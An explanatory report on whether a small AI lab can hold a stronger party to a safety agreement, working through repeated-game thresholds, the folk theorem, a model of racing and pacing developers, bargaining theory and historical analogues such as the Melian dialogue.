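# Can a small AI lab hold a dominant actor to a safety agreement? Repeated games, reputation, issue linkage and commitment between unequal parties

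## The two parties, the safety agreement and the repeated game between them

A safety agreement is any understanding, written or not, in which each party limits how it develops or uses artificial intelligence for the sake of safety. The parties are often very unequal, and a small AI laboratory may have to rely on the word of the corporation that owns it, the investor that pays for its computers, a rival many times its size, or a state. The laboratory usually argues that both sides will be better off in the long run if both stay within the limits. Whether the stronger party will keep its word for that reason depends on what each side gains by breaking the agreement, what each loses when it ends, and how often they will deal with each other again. Most of the debate draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, which has a well-developed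 account of promises that no outside authority enforces.

The stronger party here is the one that loses less if the agreement ends and can do more harm to the other. By this definition, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is still the weaker party when it negotiates with a state that can exclude it from public contracts.

### Who the parties are and what they promise

A lab and its parent company are the most tightly bound pair. The lab gives up ownership and its future research, and in return the parent promises money, some independence and some form of oversight of how the parent uses the results. When Google bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014, the deal included an AI ethics board, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*.

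An outside investor or cloud supplier has a more distant relationship with the lab. It provides capital and computing power in return for a licence to the lab's technology, and the lab may try to limit that licence. For example, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft long contained a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

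Two rivals of different size have no supply contract between them, so they must trade restraint for something else. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain between states in which the one that is behind gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A large and a small lab could strike the same kind of bargain, although the model does not show that they would.

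Finally, a government is a lab's customer but also has power over it. The lab promises access to its models, and the government promises to use them only in the agreed ways. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The two were still in court in November 2026, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

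The weaker party tends to act first, handing over something it cannot easily take back, such as a company, a licence or a working model, while the stronger party tends to promise how it will behave later. Rivals are a partial exception, since a lab that has stopped a line of research can usually restart it, and that ability is quite valuable.

### Why a single promise is weak

A numerical example makes the difficulty precise. Suppose that in each period, say a year, each party either keeps or breaks the agreement, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The table gives the payoffs for one period in arbitrary units, with the stronger party's first. A payoff covers everything a party cares about, including profit, influence and its own exposure to accidents.

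| | Weaker party keeps | Weaker party breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger party keeps** | 6, 4 | 3, 6 |
| **Stronger party breaks** | 9, 0 | 5, 1 |

Both parties prefer a working agreement to none. The stronger party gets 6 instead of 5, and the weaker party gets 4 instead of 1. The 5 and 1 are their no-agreement payoffs, which they get each period once cooperation has ended.

Suppose the two parties meet only once. If the weaker party keeps the agreement, the stronger party gets 9 by breaking it and 6 by keeping it. If the weaker party breaks it, the stronger party gets 5 by breaking it too and 3 by keeping it. The stronger party therefore does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the weaker party does. The same is true of the weaker party, which gets 6 rather than 4 by breaking the agreement if the stronger party keeps it, and 1 rather than 0 if the stronger party breaks it. So both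 break the agreement and get 5 and 1, although both would have done better with the 6 and 4 they would have got by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Talking beforehand does not help much, because a promise does not change the payoffs in the table. The stronger party can sincerely want the agreement and still gain by breaking it later. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one side cannot credibly promise to honour it.

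Paying in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Stafford and Trager considered a leader who offers a rival a lump sum to stay out of a technology race. Unless some authority can enforce the contract, the rival can take the money and keep racing. Payment by instalments fails because the leader has no reason to keep paying once it is so far ahead that the rival can no longer race effectively. A rival who foresees this will refuse the deal at the start. A court that both parties obey would change the result. A lab and its investor may well have such a court, but it is a less certain protection for a lab whose opponent is the government, or for two rivals in different countries.

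*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on the one-period reasoning by testing six large language models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the single-round versions, the models always chose the uncooperative action, including those that reason at length before answering. The reasons they gave were mostly self-interest and what they expected the other player to do. Company boards and ministries may act differently because they may feel bound by law, habit or conscience, but the experiment suggests that skill in reasoning is not enough by itself to produce cooperation.

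### How repetition changes the calculation

Most of the relationships described above last for years. A repeated game is a model of such a relationship, in which the same parties face the same choice many times and each can respond to what the other did before. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) note in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the fear of retaliation may then lead to outcomes that would not otherwise occur.

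How much the fear of retaliation matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. It reflects both the party's patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. A manager under pressure to show results this quarter, for example, gives next year less weight. Tewolde and colleagues used only the chance of continuation, with a biased coin toss after each round to determine whether there would be another. In real dealings, the discount factor is the product of the two. If a company values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's and sees an 80 per cent chance that the agreement will still matter by then, its discount factor is 0.76. If that chance falls to 75 per cent, the discount factor falls to about 0.71.

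The simplest way to retaliate is the strategy called grim trigger. A party that follows it cooperates until the other side breaks the agreement once, and never again after that. Let *k* be a party's payoff from keeping the agreement while the other side also keeps it, *b* its payoff in the period in which it alone breaks the agreement, and *n* its no-agreement payoff. If both sides follow grim trigger, a party that always keeps the agreement receives *k* in every period. With discounting, that stream is worth

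*k* + δ*k* + δ²*k* + … = *k* / (1 − δ).

A party that breaks the agreement now receives *b* once and *n* in every later period, which is worth

*b* + δ*n* / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives *k* ≥ (1 − δ)*b* + δ*n*, and solving for δ gives

**δ ≥ (*b* − *k*) / (*b* − *n*).**

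The right-hand side is the party's threshold, the lowest discount factor at which it does no worse by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. The threshold is (9 − 6) / (9 − 5) = 0.75 for the stronger party and (6 − 4) / (6 − 1) = 0.40 for the weaker party.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the stronger party gets 60 from keeping the agreement and 54 from breaking it, so it stays. With a discount factor of 0.6, it gets 15 from keeping the agreement and 16.5 from breaking it, so it leaves. The weaker party, also at 0.6, would get 10 from keeping the agreement and only 7.5 from breaking it, so it would much rather continue. If both parties have the same discount factor and it lies between 0.40 and 0.75, grim trigger cannot sustain the agreement, because the stronger party gains by breaking it even though the weaker one wants to honour it.

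### Why the stronger party is harder to hold

The threshold depends on how the immediate gain from breaking the agreement compares with the later loss. The stronger party gains 3 at once, then loses 1 per period as its payoff falls from 6 to 5. The weaker party gains 2 at once, then loses 3 per period. The stronger party therefore has a somewhat larger temptation and a much smaller punishment, and the smaller punishment is the main reason its threshold is higher. If its no-agreement payoff were 4 instead of 5, and all else were equal, its threshold would drop from 0.75 to 0.60. With a no-agreement payoff of 5.5, the threshold would rise to about 0.86. With a payoff of 6, it would reach 1, which no party that discounts the future at all can meet, because the stronger party would lose nothing when the agreement ended.

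An appeal to shared interests can therefore be true and still not be enough. In the example, the stronger party has a long-run interest in the agreement, worth 1 in every period it lasts. That interest is enough only if its discounted value outweighs a single gain of 3.

Punishment also hurts the party that carries it out. When the weaker party ends cooperation after a breach, it gives up 3 per period to withhold 1 from the stronger party. This gives it a strong reason to accept an apology and start again, and a stronger party that expects forgiveness has less to fear from a breach than the formula implies. The threshold of 0.75 is therefore somewhat optimistic.

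The calculation is optimistic in other ways too. It assumes that the weaker party sees a breach before the next period begins, and it leaves out any catastrophe hazard, the chance per period of a disaster that ends both parties' payoffs. It also keeps the payoffs the same for ever, which is hard to believe of AI development. Stafford and Trager criticised ordinary repeated-game models of arms races for this reason, because such models do not let stocks of weapons or knowledge build up from one period to the next. A lab's bargaining position in five years depends on what both sides have learned by then. The example is best read as describing incentives at one moment, and it needs recalculating whenever the balance between the parties shifts.

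A fixed end date does even more damage. Suppose both sides know that their agreement will expire after ten years. In the tenth year neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both break it. Both can foresee this in the ninth year, so good conduct that year earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Fudenberg and Maskin confirmed that in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed finite horizon, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every period. They added that anecdotes and experiments suggest players do cooperate when the number of rounds is finite but large. One explanation, which they credited to David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, is that players are unsure of each other. If there is even a small chance that one party is the kind that always punishes a breach, the other has reason to behave well for a time, and the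 first has reason to maintain that reputation.

### What the folk theorem does and does not establish

Above the thresholds the agreement can last, but it may not. The general result is the folk theorem, which has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). As Fudenberg and Maskin restated it, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the one-period game. They can do so by returning to that equilibrium for good after any breach. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In the example, the one-period equilibrium is that both parties break the agreement, so Friedman's punishment is grim trigger.

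Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result by allowing harsher punishments. They defined a player's reservation value as the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it responds as well as it can. They proved that in any two-player game, sufficiently patient players can sustain every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than its reservation value. The players would carry out the punishments in this proof because a player who failed to punish would be punished in turn.

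In the running example, the harsher punishments add nothing. The worst the weaker party can do to the stronger one is break the agreement, and the stronger party's best reply earns it 5, the same as its no-agreement payoff. So no pattern of threats can secure full compliance from a stronger party whose discount factor is below 0.75. That would require changing the payoffs or raising the discount factor.

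But the theorem also allows some very lopsided arrangements. Suppose the stronger party breaks the limits every second period, the weaker party tolerates it, and any further breach ends the arrangement for good. The average payoffs are 7.5 for the stronger party and 2 for the weaker one, which is still more than the 1 the weaker party would get with no agreement. The required discount factors also change, to about 0.50 for the stronger party and 0.74 for the weaker one. By tolerating a breach every second period, the weaker party can keep a partner too impatient to comply fully, but it must now be the more patient of the two. Even if the stronger party broke the limits two periods out of three, the weaker party would average 1.33, slightly more than with no agreement, though such an arrangement may no longer deserve to be called a safety agreement.

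Both parties breaking the agreement in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. If each expects the other to break it, neither gains by keeping its word alone. Uncertainty about the other party's character does not narrow the range of possible outcomes either. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that even if the players suspect each other of irrationality only very slightly, a long finite game can produce any outcome that an infinite one can, depending on the kind of irrationality they suspect.

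The folk theorem therefore shows only what is possible. A lab that points to a long shared future has shown, at best, that its partner could find it worthwhile to keep the agreement. Which of the many possible outcomes the two reach depends on what they expect of each other and on facts about their dealings that the theorem takes as given. One such fact is whether the partners stay the same. In the language-model experiments, Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation produced by repetition deteriorated drastically once the agents' partners varied. The same may happen when a dominant company deals with a changing set of small labs, though experiments on software agents are weak evidence about companies.

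There are three views on how to fill the gap. One is that shared long-run interests can hold a stronger party to an agreement. Another is that a stronger party complies only while it needs the weaker one. The third is that weaker parties must act together to deter a breach. These views differ on five questions: whether breaking a promise to a small lab damages a dominant actor's reputation; whether linking safety to compute, money or knowledge keeps the stronger party in the agreement; whether boards, contracts and published policies bind it; whether the weaker party can detect a breach while it can still respond; and under what conditions bargaining between unequal parties collapses.

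## The view that shared long-run interests can hold a stronger party to an agreement

Supporters of this view argue that a stronger party can keep an agreement out of self-interest, because it can see that years of cooperation are worth more than one profitable breach. In the running example, this is true only if the stronger party's discount factor is at least 0.75. Supporters think that real companies and governments often have discount factors that high, or that their actual payoffs favour the agreement more than the example's 9, 6 and 5 do.

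### Why a leader might restrain itself

The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane set out the general argument in their 1985 article *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*. By anarchy they meant the lack of a common government over states. They said cooperation depends on how far the parties' interests overlap, how many parties there are, and the "shadow of the future", which is how much later dealings affect a choice made now. They argued that this shadow has the most effect when the parties look far ahead, the stakes recur regularly, and each side learns reliably and quickly what the other has done.

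Commercial relationships often meet these conditions. A lab and its cloud supplier settle bills and renew capacity for years, and no single transaction is worth as much as the whole relationship. Axelrod and Keohane thought cooperation was harder to sustain in military affairs, where a successful surprise attack can end the repeated game. A dominant developer that expects one decisive breakthrough is closer to the military case.

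A leader can also restrain itself to make the relationship last. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied how the winners of major wars rebuilt relations between states. He argued that a victor can use its newly gained power to dominate other states, abandon them, or build an order they will accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It does this by joining institutions that limit its own freedom, trading short-term gains for longer-term ones. Ikenberry's main example is the United States, which led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods economic institutions between 1944 and 1951, when no other state could have forced it to.

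Ikenberry argued that inequality helps the parties reach an agreement, because a greater disparity gives the leader more restraint to offer and weaker states more reason to want the protection it offers. The institutions "limit the returns to power", so losing one dispute doesn't mean losing everything.

The running example shows why a stronger party might accept such limits. Suppose its discount factor is 0.7, which is too low for the agreement to last. The weaker party foresees a breach and refuses to sign, so the stronger party gets 5 in every period. If the stronger party now accepts rules that cut its payoff from a breach from 9 to 8, the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement drops from 0.75 to about 0.67. The agreement can then hold, and the stronger party gets 6 in every period, having given up only a gain it could have made by cheating.

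The historical case is weaker than it first appears. Ikenberry acknowledged that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised his account of strategic restraint but doubted that institutions bind the powerful. When Ikenberry returned to the argument in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), he had to consider the Iraq War and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-1945 order. An order that lasts seventy years is still a considerable success, and seventy years is further ahead than most AI companies plan. But a victor has a good reason to lock in its position if it expects its advantage to fade, while a developer that expects its lead to grow may prefer to wait.

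Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied similar reasoning to AI developers. They named five conditions that favour cooperation, and four of them correspond to entries in the payoff table:

- Shared upside is a high payoff when both sides keep the agreement, the 6 and 4 in the example.
- Shared downside is a low payoff when both break it, the 5 and 1.
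- Low advantage means that a party gains little by breaking the agreement alone, for which it gets 9 or 6.
- Low exposure means that a party loses little if it alone keeps the agreement, for which it gets 3 or 0.

The fifth condition is high trust, meaning confidence that the other side will cooperate. The stronger party in the example has very little shared downside, since 5 is almost as good as 6.

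The paper is best read as an early statement of the view, since it dates from more than three years before ChatGPT. Much of its advice was to correct mistaken beliefs. Askell and colleagues thought that people paid too much attention to relative gains, wrongly believed they could ignore safety risks, and overestimated how far the parties' interests diverged. Better information helps when a disagreement rests on a mistake, but it won't persuade a stronger party that has correctly worked out how well it would do without the lab.

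### How a shared danger changes the calculation

The strongest argument for this view is that a large enough catastrophe would end the profits of a dominant company as well as those of a small lab. In the earlier example, the stronger party has a discount factor of 0.7. Without a risk of catastrophe, keeping the agreement is worth 6 / 0.3 = 20 to it, and breaking it is worth 9 + 0.7 × 5 / 0.3, or about 20.7, so it breaks the agreement.

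Now suppose that without the agreement there is a catastrophe hazard *h* in each period, starting with the period of the breach, and that the agreement removes this hazard completely. A party that breaks the agreement still receives its 9 at once. But it reaches the next period only if no disaster happens first, so its discount factor for later payoffs falls from 0.7 to *d* = 0.7(1 − *h*). Breaking the agreement is then worth

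9 + 5*d* / (1 − *d*),

while keeping it is still worth 20. The two are equal when *d* is 0.6875, which means a hazard of about 1.8 per cent. If the hazard is any higher, the stronger party keeps the agreement. So a danger of less than one in fifty per period is enough to change its decision.

The result depends on the agreement reducing the danger. Suppose the hazard is 10 per cent whether the agreement holds or not, perhaps because the main risk comes from a third developer that never signed. Keeping the agreement is then worth 6 / 0.37, or 16.2, and breaking it is worth 9 + 5 × 0.63 / 0.37, or 17.5. The stronger party breaks it, and by a larger margin than if there were no danger at all, because a hazard that nobody can reduce only lowers the discount factor.

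| Hazard per period without the agreement | Hazard per period with it | Value of keeping | Value of breaking | Stronger party's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20.0 | 20.7 | Breaks |
| 3% | 0% | 20.0 | 19.6 | Keeps |
| 10% | 0% | 20.0 | 17.5 | Keeps |
| 10% | 5% | 17.9 | 17.5 | Keeps |
| 10% | 10% | 16.2 | 17.5 | Breaks |

If the hazard without an agreement is 10 per cent, the agreement only has to cut it to about 6 per cent for the stronger party to stay. But the stronger party also has to believe the figures. If the lab thinks the agreement removes a hazard of 3 per cent and the stronger party thinks it removes only 1 per cent, the stronger party values a breach at 20.3 and leaves. Axelrod and Keohane made a similar point about states: how they act depends on how their leaders perceive their interests. In AI, where nobody has observed the catastrophe, two honest parties can easily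 disagree by more than two percentage points.

The argument from shared interests also depends on who causes the danger. If it comes almost entirely from the stronger party's own systems, the stronger party can reduce it by being careful, whether or not it has promised the lab anything. The shared danger then gives it a reason for caution but no particular reason to honour the agreement. The argument is stronger when the lab could cause a disaster itself, or knows something about preventing one that the stronger party doesn't.

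### A model of two developers and one disaster

The hazard is fixed in the calculation above. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets it depend on what the developers do. The paper was written in September 2026, soon after the heads of several American AI firms publicly supported slowing down, and it examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

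In this model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its starting capability plus everything it has added since. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. This report calls it the "safety level" to avoid confusion with the unrelated threshold for the discount factor.

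Both firms face a risk of disaster only when the more capable firm is above the safety level. That risk stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above that level, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a system already above the safety level remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow at the rate α − β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways in which the firms might behave:

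- In the racing profile, both firms race at all times.
- In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the firm ahead decides whether and when to wait for it. Once they are level, they race up to the safety level and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they find themselves level but slightly above it, they pause. If they are too far above it, they race on.

Suppose two firms are level with each other and exactly at the safety level. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, their profits grow faster, by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but they face the hazard, which can change as the race goes on. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make the race worth the same. Both firms prefer pacing if the effective hazard is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β).

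A leader that slows down alone gives up more profit, because its own growth contributes (1 − *g*)α less and its rival doesn't slow down in return. Slowing down against a rival that always races is therefore worthwhile only if the effective hazard is greater than (1 − *g*)α. These two cutoffs separate the three regions in the paper's first theorem. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

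| Effective hazard in the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is the pacing profile an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The theorem concerns Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm bases its choices only on current capabilities and the safety level. In the lowest region, a firm can profitably leave any arrangement to pace forever, because racing earns it more whatever its rival does. In the highest region, the danger is so great that a leader would slow down for a time even if its rival never did. Shared interest alone rules out a permanent race only in the highest region.

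Fudenberg and Koh also show that a higher hazard, greater patience and faster safety research all favour pacing. A small lab can therefore do more than appeal to its partner, since it can do safety research that raises *g* and so reduces the advantage of racing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

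A shared danger can also provide some protection when the firms have no agreement. If two firms start level, either can pause and rely on its rival's wish to survive. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster in every equilibrium, including those in which firms respond to the whole history of play. The result requires safety research to advance at more than half the firms' maximum speed and the firms to be fairly impatient, with a discount rate above α.

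### What happens when one developer is ahead

The pacing profile looks rather different from the safety agreements that small labs usually seek. The weaker firm races without limits until it catches up. The stronger firm bears all the losses from waiting, including the loss of its lead. Fudenberg and Koh explain that the weaker firm has to hurry because the stronger firm would find waiting less attractive if it slowed down.

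Whether the leader waits depends on how far it has advanced beyond the safety level. If the gap is small, it pauses and lets the follower catch up, although in some cases it races a little further first. If the gap is large, pausing would mean losing growth for a long time while the danger continued, so the leader races on for ever, even though a disaster would harm it too. Appealing to shared interests therefore works least well on the developer that has taken the greatest risks.

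The model also probably understates the weaker firm's disadvantage, because it gives both firms the same payoff function and the same maximum speed. In the example with *g* = 1/2, a follower 0.1 units of capability behind a pacing leader needs 0.2 units of time to catch up. If the follower's maximum speed were 0.6 instead of 1, it would need five times as long. At 0.5 or less, it would never catch up, however long the leader waited. A small lab with a fraction of its rival's computing power could well be in that position.

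One of the paper's later results relaxes the first of these assumptions by giving each firm its own profit function. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that both start at the safety level and punish any departure from pacing with a permanent race (grim trigger). As long as the hazard is never so high that the threat to race stops being credible, this strategy sustains joint pacing if and only if each firm values joint pacing at least as much as a joint race, at every capability level they will reach. A higher combined payoff from pacing isn't enough. Whether the arrangement survives depends on the firm that gets more out of racing, just as it depended on the stronger party's threshold in the running example.

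The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. But the firms in the main model can observe each other's capabilities, and pacing becomes harder to sustain if they can hide their progress. The paper contains no data on real companies, so it can show which conditions matter but not whether they hold.

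### Long horizons in the laboratory

Experiments can at least test whether people respond to the prospect of future play as the theory assumes. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As in the language-model experiments, chance decided when each game between two players ended. A 2016 manuscript of the survey covers 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices.

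Longer horizons increase cooperation, but mostly after players have learned from experience to cooperate when another round is likely and to stop when it is not. For one set of payoffs, the manuscript estimates that beginners cooperate in the first round with a new partner 49 per cent of the time when the chance of another round is about 10 per cent, and 62 per cent of the time when it is about 90 per cent. By the time players reach their fifteenth partner, the same change in the chance of another round raises cooperation from 20 to 81 per cent.

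By the seventh partner, 14 per cent of players cooperated in the first round when the discount factor was too low to sustain cooperation, and 49 per cent did so when it was high enough. This supports the theory's claim that players respond to these incentives, but about half of them still defected in the first round when lasting cooperation was possible.

One reason is that the threshold assumes the other side starts by cooperating, and a player can't be sure it will. Dal Bó and Fréchette also examined a stricter test, called risk dominance. A game passes if a player would still do best with grim trigger when the other is equally likely to use grim trigger or to break the agreement every time. In the running example, this test raises the stronger party's threshold from 0.75 to about 0.83 and the weaker party's from 0.40 to 0.50. By the seventh partner, 56 per cent of players cooperated in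 games that passed the stricter test, compared with 16 per cent in games that failed it.

Passing even this test doesn't guarantee cooperation, especially when the temptation to breach is large. Dal Bó and Fréchette measure temptation as the gain from a lone breach divided by what mutual cooperation adds to the no-agreement payoff. In the running example, this ratio is 3 for the stronger party and about 0.67 for the weaker one. The highest in their data is 2.57. In games with that ratio, about 30 per cent of players cooperated with their seventh partner when the chance of another round was 90 per cent, and 60 per cent when it was 95 per cent. In theory, a 72 per cent chance would have been enough to sustain cooperation.

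These numbers don't apply directly to a lab and its investor. The two players in each experiment had the same payoffs, so the results don't show what happens when one side has much less to lose. Companies also have lawyers and can talk before they act. Still, the experiments give little support to the idea that a strong party will cooperate as soon as its discount factor passes the threshold. The discount factor probably needs to be well above that.

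Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that players were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were now usually playing with someone else. A dominant company that has had good experiences with one small lab may be more willing to trust the next, and bad experiences could make it less willing.

### Why a shared interest may not be enough

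The main objection to this view is that, in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's theorem, racing is still an equilibrium even though both firms would do better by pacing together and may know it. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, the discount rate is 3 and the other numbers are as before. If both firms start at the safety level, each gets a payoff, relative to its initial profits, of 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race. As in the running example, whether they reach the better outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

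Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that is exactly at the safety level and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If it slows down until the rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396. If it races from the start, it gets 0.3448. A leader that expects its rival to race will therefore race too, and appealing to their common interest in survival won't change its decision unless that also changes its expectation.

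Supporters of the view can fairly reply that the leader risks little by trying. In this example, it loses only about 1.5 per cent of its payoff if its rival fails to respond. If the rival does respond and both firms pace from then on, the leader's payoff under the model's formulas is about 0.370, a gain of roughly 7 per cent. The leader should therefore be willing to wait if it sees at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will join it. Talks, public commitments and a record of past cooperation don't alter the payoffs, but they could plausibly raise the leader's estimate of that chance to the level required. This is also why Askell and colleagues wanted developers to have common knowledge of their shared interests, so that each knows that the others understand them too.

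The reply becomes weaker as the parties become more unequal. If the leader in the same example is 0.2 units ahead instead of 0.1, waiting is worthwhile only if it sees at least a 48 per cent chance of a response. If its lead is more than about 0.29 units, waiting is worse than racing for ever even if the rival is certain to respond, because the leader gives up too much while the rival catches up. Trust can therefore solve the problem when the two developers are nearly level, but not when one is far enough ahead. The exact figures depend on the numbers chosen for the example.

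## The view that a stronger party complies only while it needs the weaker one

On this view, a stronger party keeps a safety agreement only as long as it would lose something by ending it. Proponents accept that both sides can gain from cooperation, but deny that this protects the weaker side once the stronger one can get most of what it wants alone.

### Two old statements of the view

The best-known statement of this view is the Melian dialogue in Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*. In 416 BC Athens sent a force to Melos, an island neutral between Athens and its rival Sparta, and demanded that it submit. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss whether the demand was right. In Rex Warner's translation, they told the Melians that "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel".

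The Melians answered by appealing to Athens' long-run interest. They argued that fair treatment of the weak was a common protection, which Athens needed as much as anyone because it would face terrible revenge if it ever fell. The Athenians rejected this, replying that their subjects would take friendship with a neutral Melos as a sign of weakness. When the Melians refused to submit, Athens besieged the island, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

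Athens lost the war in 404 BC, so the danger the Melians described was real. But sparing one small island would have done little to reduce that danger, and a danger gives a party no reason to keep an agreement that doesn't reduce it. Thucydides composed the speeches himself, so the dialogue is better evidence of how people argued about power than of what the envoys said.

The philosopher David Hume applied a similar idea to justice in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak ever to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humans would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. Baier explains in *Hume on Resentment* that such creatures could obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, but would neither help make the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them.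 A lab in that position might still be treated kindly, but it would depend entirely on the stronger party's goodwill.

### Whether mutual advantage protects a party with little to offer

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known modern attempt to base moral constraints on mutual advantage. Gauthier argued that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", who keeps agreements with people disposed to keep theirs, even when breaking an agreement would be more advantageous. Because people can partly see each other's dispositions, a constrained maximiser gets offers of cooperation that a known cheat does not.

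Gauthier also restricted the starting point of the bargain. Nobody may improve their own position by worsening someone else's, so gains from coercion don't count. Under this rule, a company could not cut off a lab's computing power and then use the lab's desperation as the starting point for negotiation.

Both ideas would help a small lab, but only while it has something to contribute. A party constrains itself to gain the benefits of being accepted as a partner, so it has no such reason to constrain itself toward someone who can offer it nothing. Gauthier accepted this consequence and placed animals and people with severe congenital disabilities outside the scope of a morality based on mutual benefit. A lab that had already handed over its models and had nothing more to give would be in much the same position, unless the stronger party cared how other potential partners viewed its treatment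 of the lab.

### How much need is enough

In the running example, the stronger party's threshold rises with its no-agreement payoff, until at 6 no degree of patience is enough. Rearranging the threshold formula shows how much the stronger party must need the agreement:

***k* − *n* ≥ (*b* − *k*)(1 − δ) / δ.**

The left-hand side is the stronger party's need for the agreement, meaning what it loses in each period without it. The stronger party gains 3 from a breach, so with a discount factor of 0.75 it complies only if this need is at least 1 per period. The minimum falls to 0.33 with a discount factor of 0.9 and to 0.03 with 0.99.

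A very patient party will therefore comply even if it needs the lab only slightly, which supports the view that shared long-run interests can hold it to an agreement. But patience has this effect only if the party still gains something from the agreement. When the stronger party hires its own safety researchers, trains its own models or finds another supplier, its payoff without an agreement rises. With a discount factor of 0.9, it leaves once that payoff passes about 5.67.

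The lab can also increase the left-hand side by making a breach worse for the stronger party. For example, if the lab could respond to a breach by licensing its work to a competitor, the stronger party's no-agreement payoff might fall by 0.5 per period. "Need" in this broad sense includes fear of what the weaker party could do. Measuring need by payoffs keeps the view testable, because otherwise its supporters could explain every kept promise by some need that nobody had noticed.

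### How bargaining power sets the terms

So far the terms have stayed at 6 and 4. In practice, a stronger party that needs the lab less can ask for better terms before it walks away. John Nash's bargaining solution (1950) predicts what it will get. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal, and selects the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that point.

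Suppose the lab can compensate the stronger party, perhaps with a cheaper licence, so that they can divide their joint payoff of 10 in any way. Without an agreement the stronger party gets 5 and the lab gets 1, so the agreement creates a gain of 4. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. An equal split of 2 each gives a product of 4, compared with 3 for a split of 3 and 1. The final payoffs are therefore 7 for the stronger party and 3 for the lab, which has to pay the stronger party 1 per period.

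The payment makes the agreement easier to sustain. A stronger party that breaks the agreement while the lab still complies now gets 10, including that period's payment, so its threshold is (10 − 7) / (10 − 5) = 0.60. A lab that breaks the agreement also stops paying and gets 6, so its threshold is (6 − 3) / (6 − 1) = 0.60. Two parties with a discount factor of 0.7 could not sustain the original terms, but they can sustain the terms with the payment, which are worse for the lab.

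| Stronger party's no-agreement payoff | Nash terms (stronger, weaker) | Stronger party's threshold | Weaker party's threshold | Stronger party's threshold on the original terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7, 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 7.5, 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | None below 1 |
| 7 | 8, 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | None below 1 |
| 8 | 8.5, 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.90 | None below 1 |
| 9 | Nothing to divide | – | – | None below 1 |

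Renegotiation can therefore keep an agreement in force well after the original terms have failed. But the lab has to give up more each time the stronger party becomes more independent, and both sides have to be more patient. The lab must also have something to offer that the stronger party wants, which means the stronger party still needs the lab in a sense.

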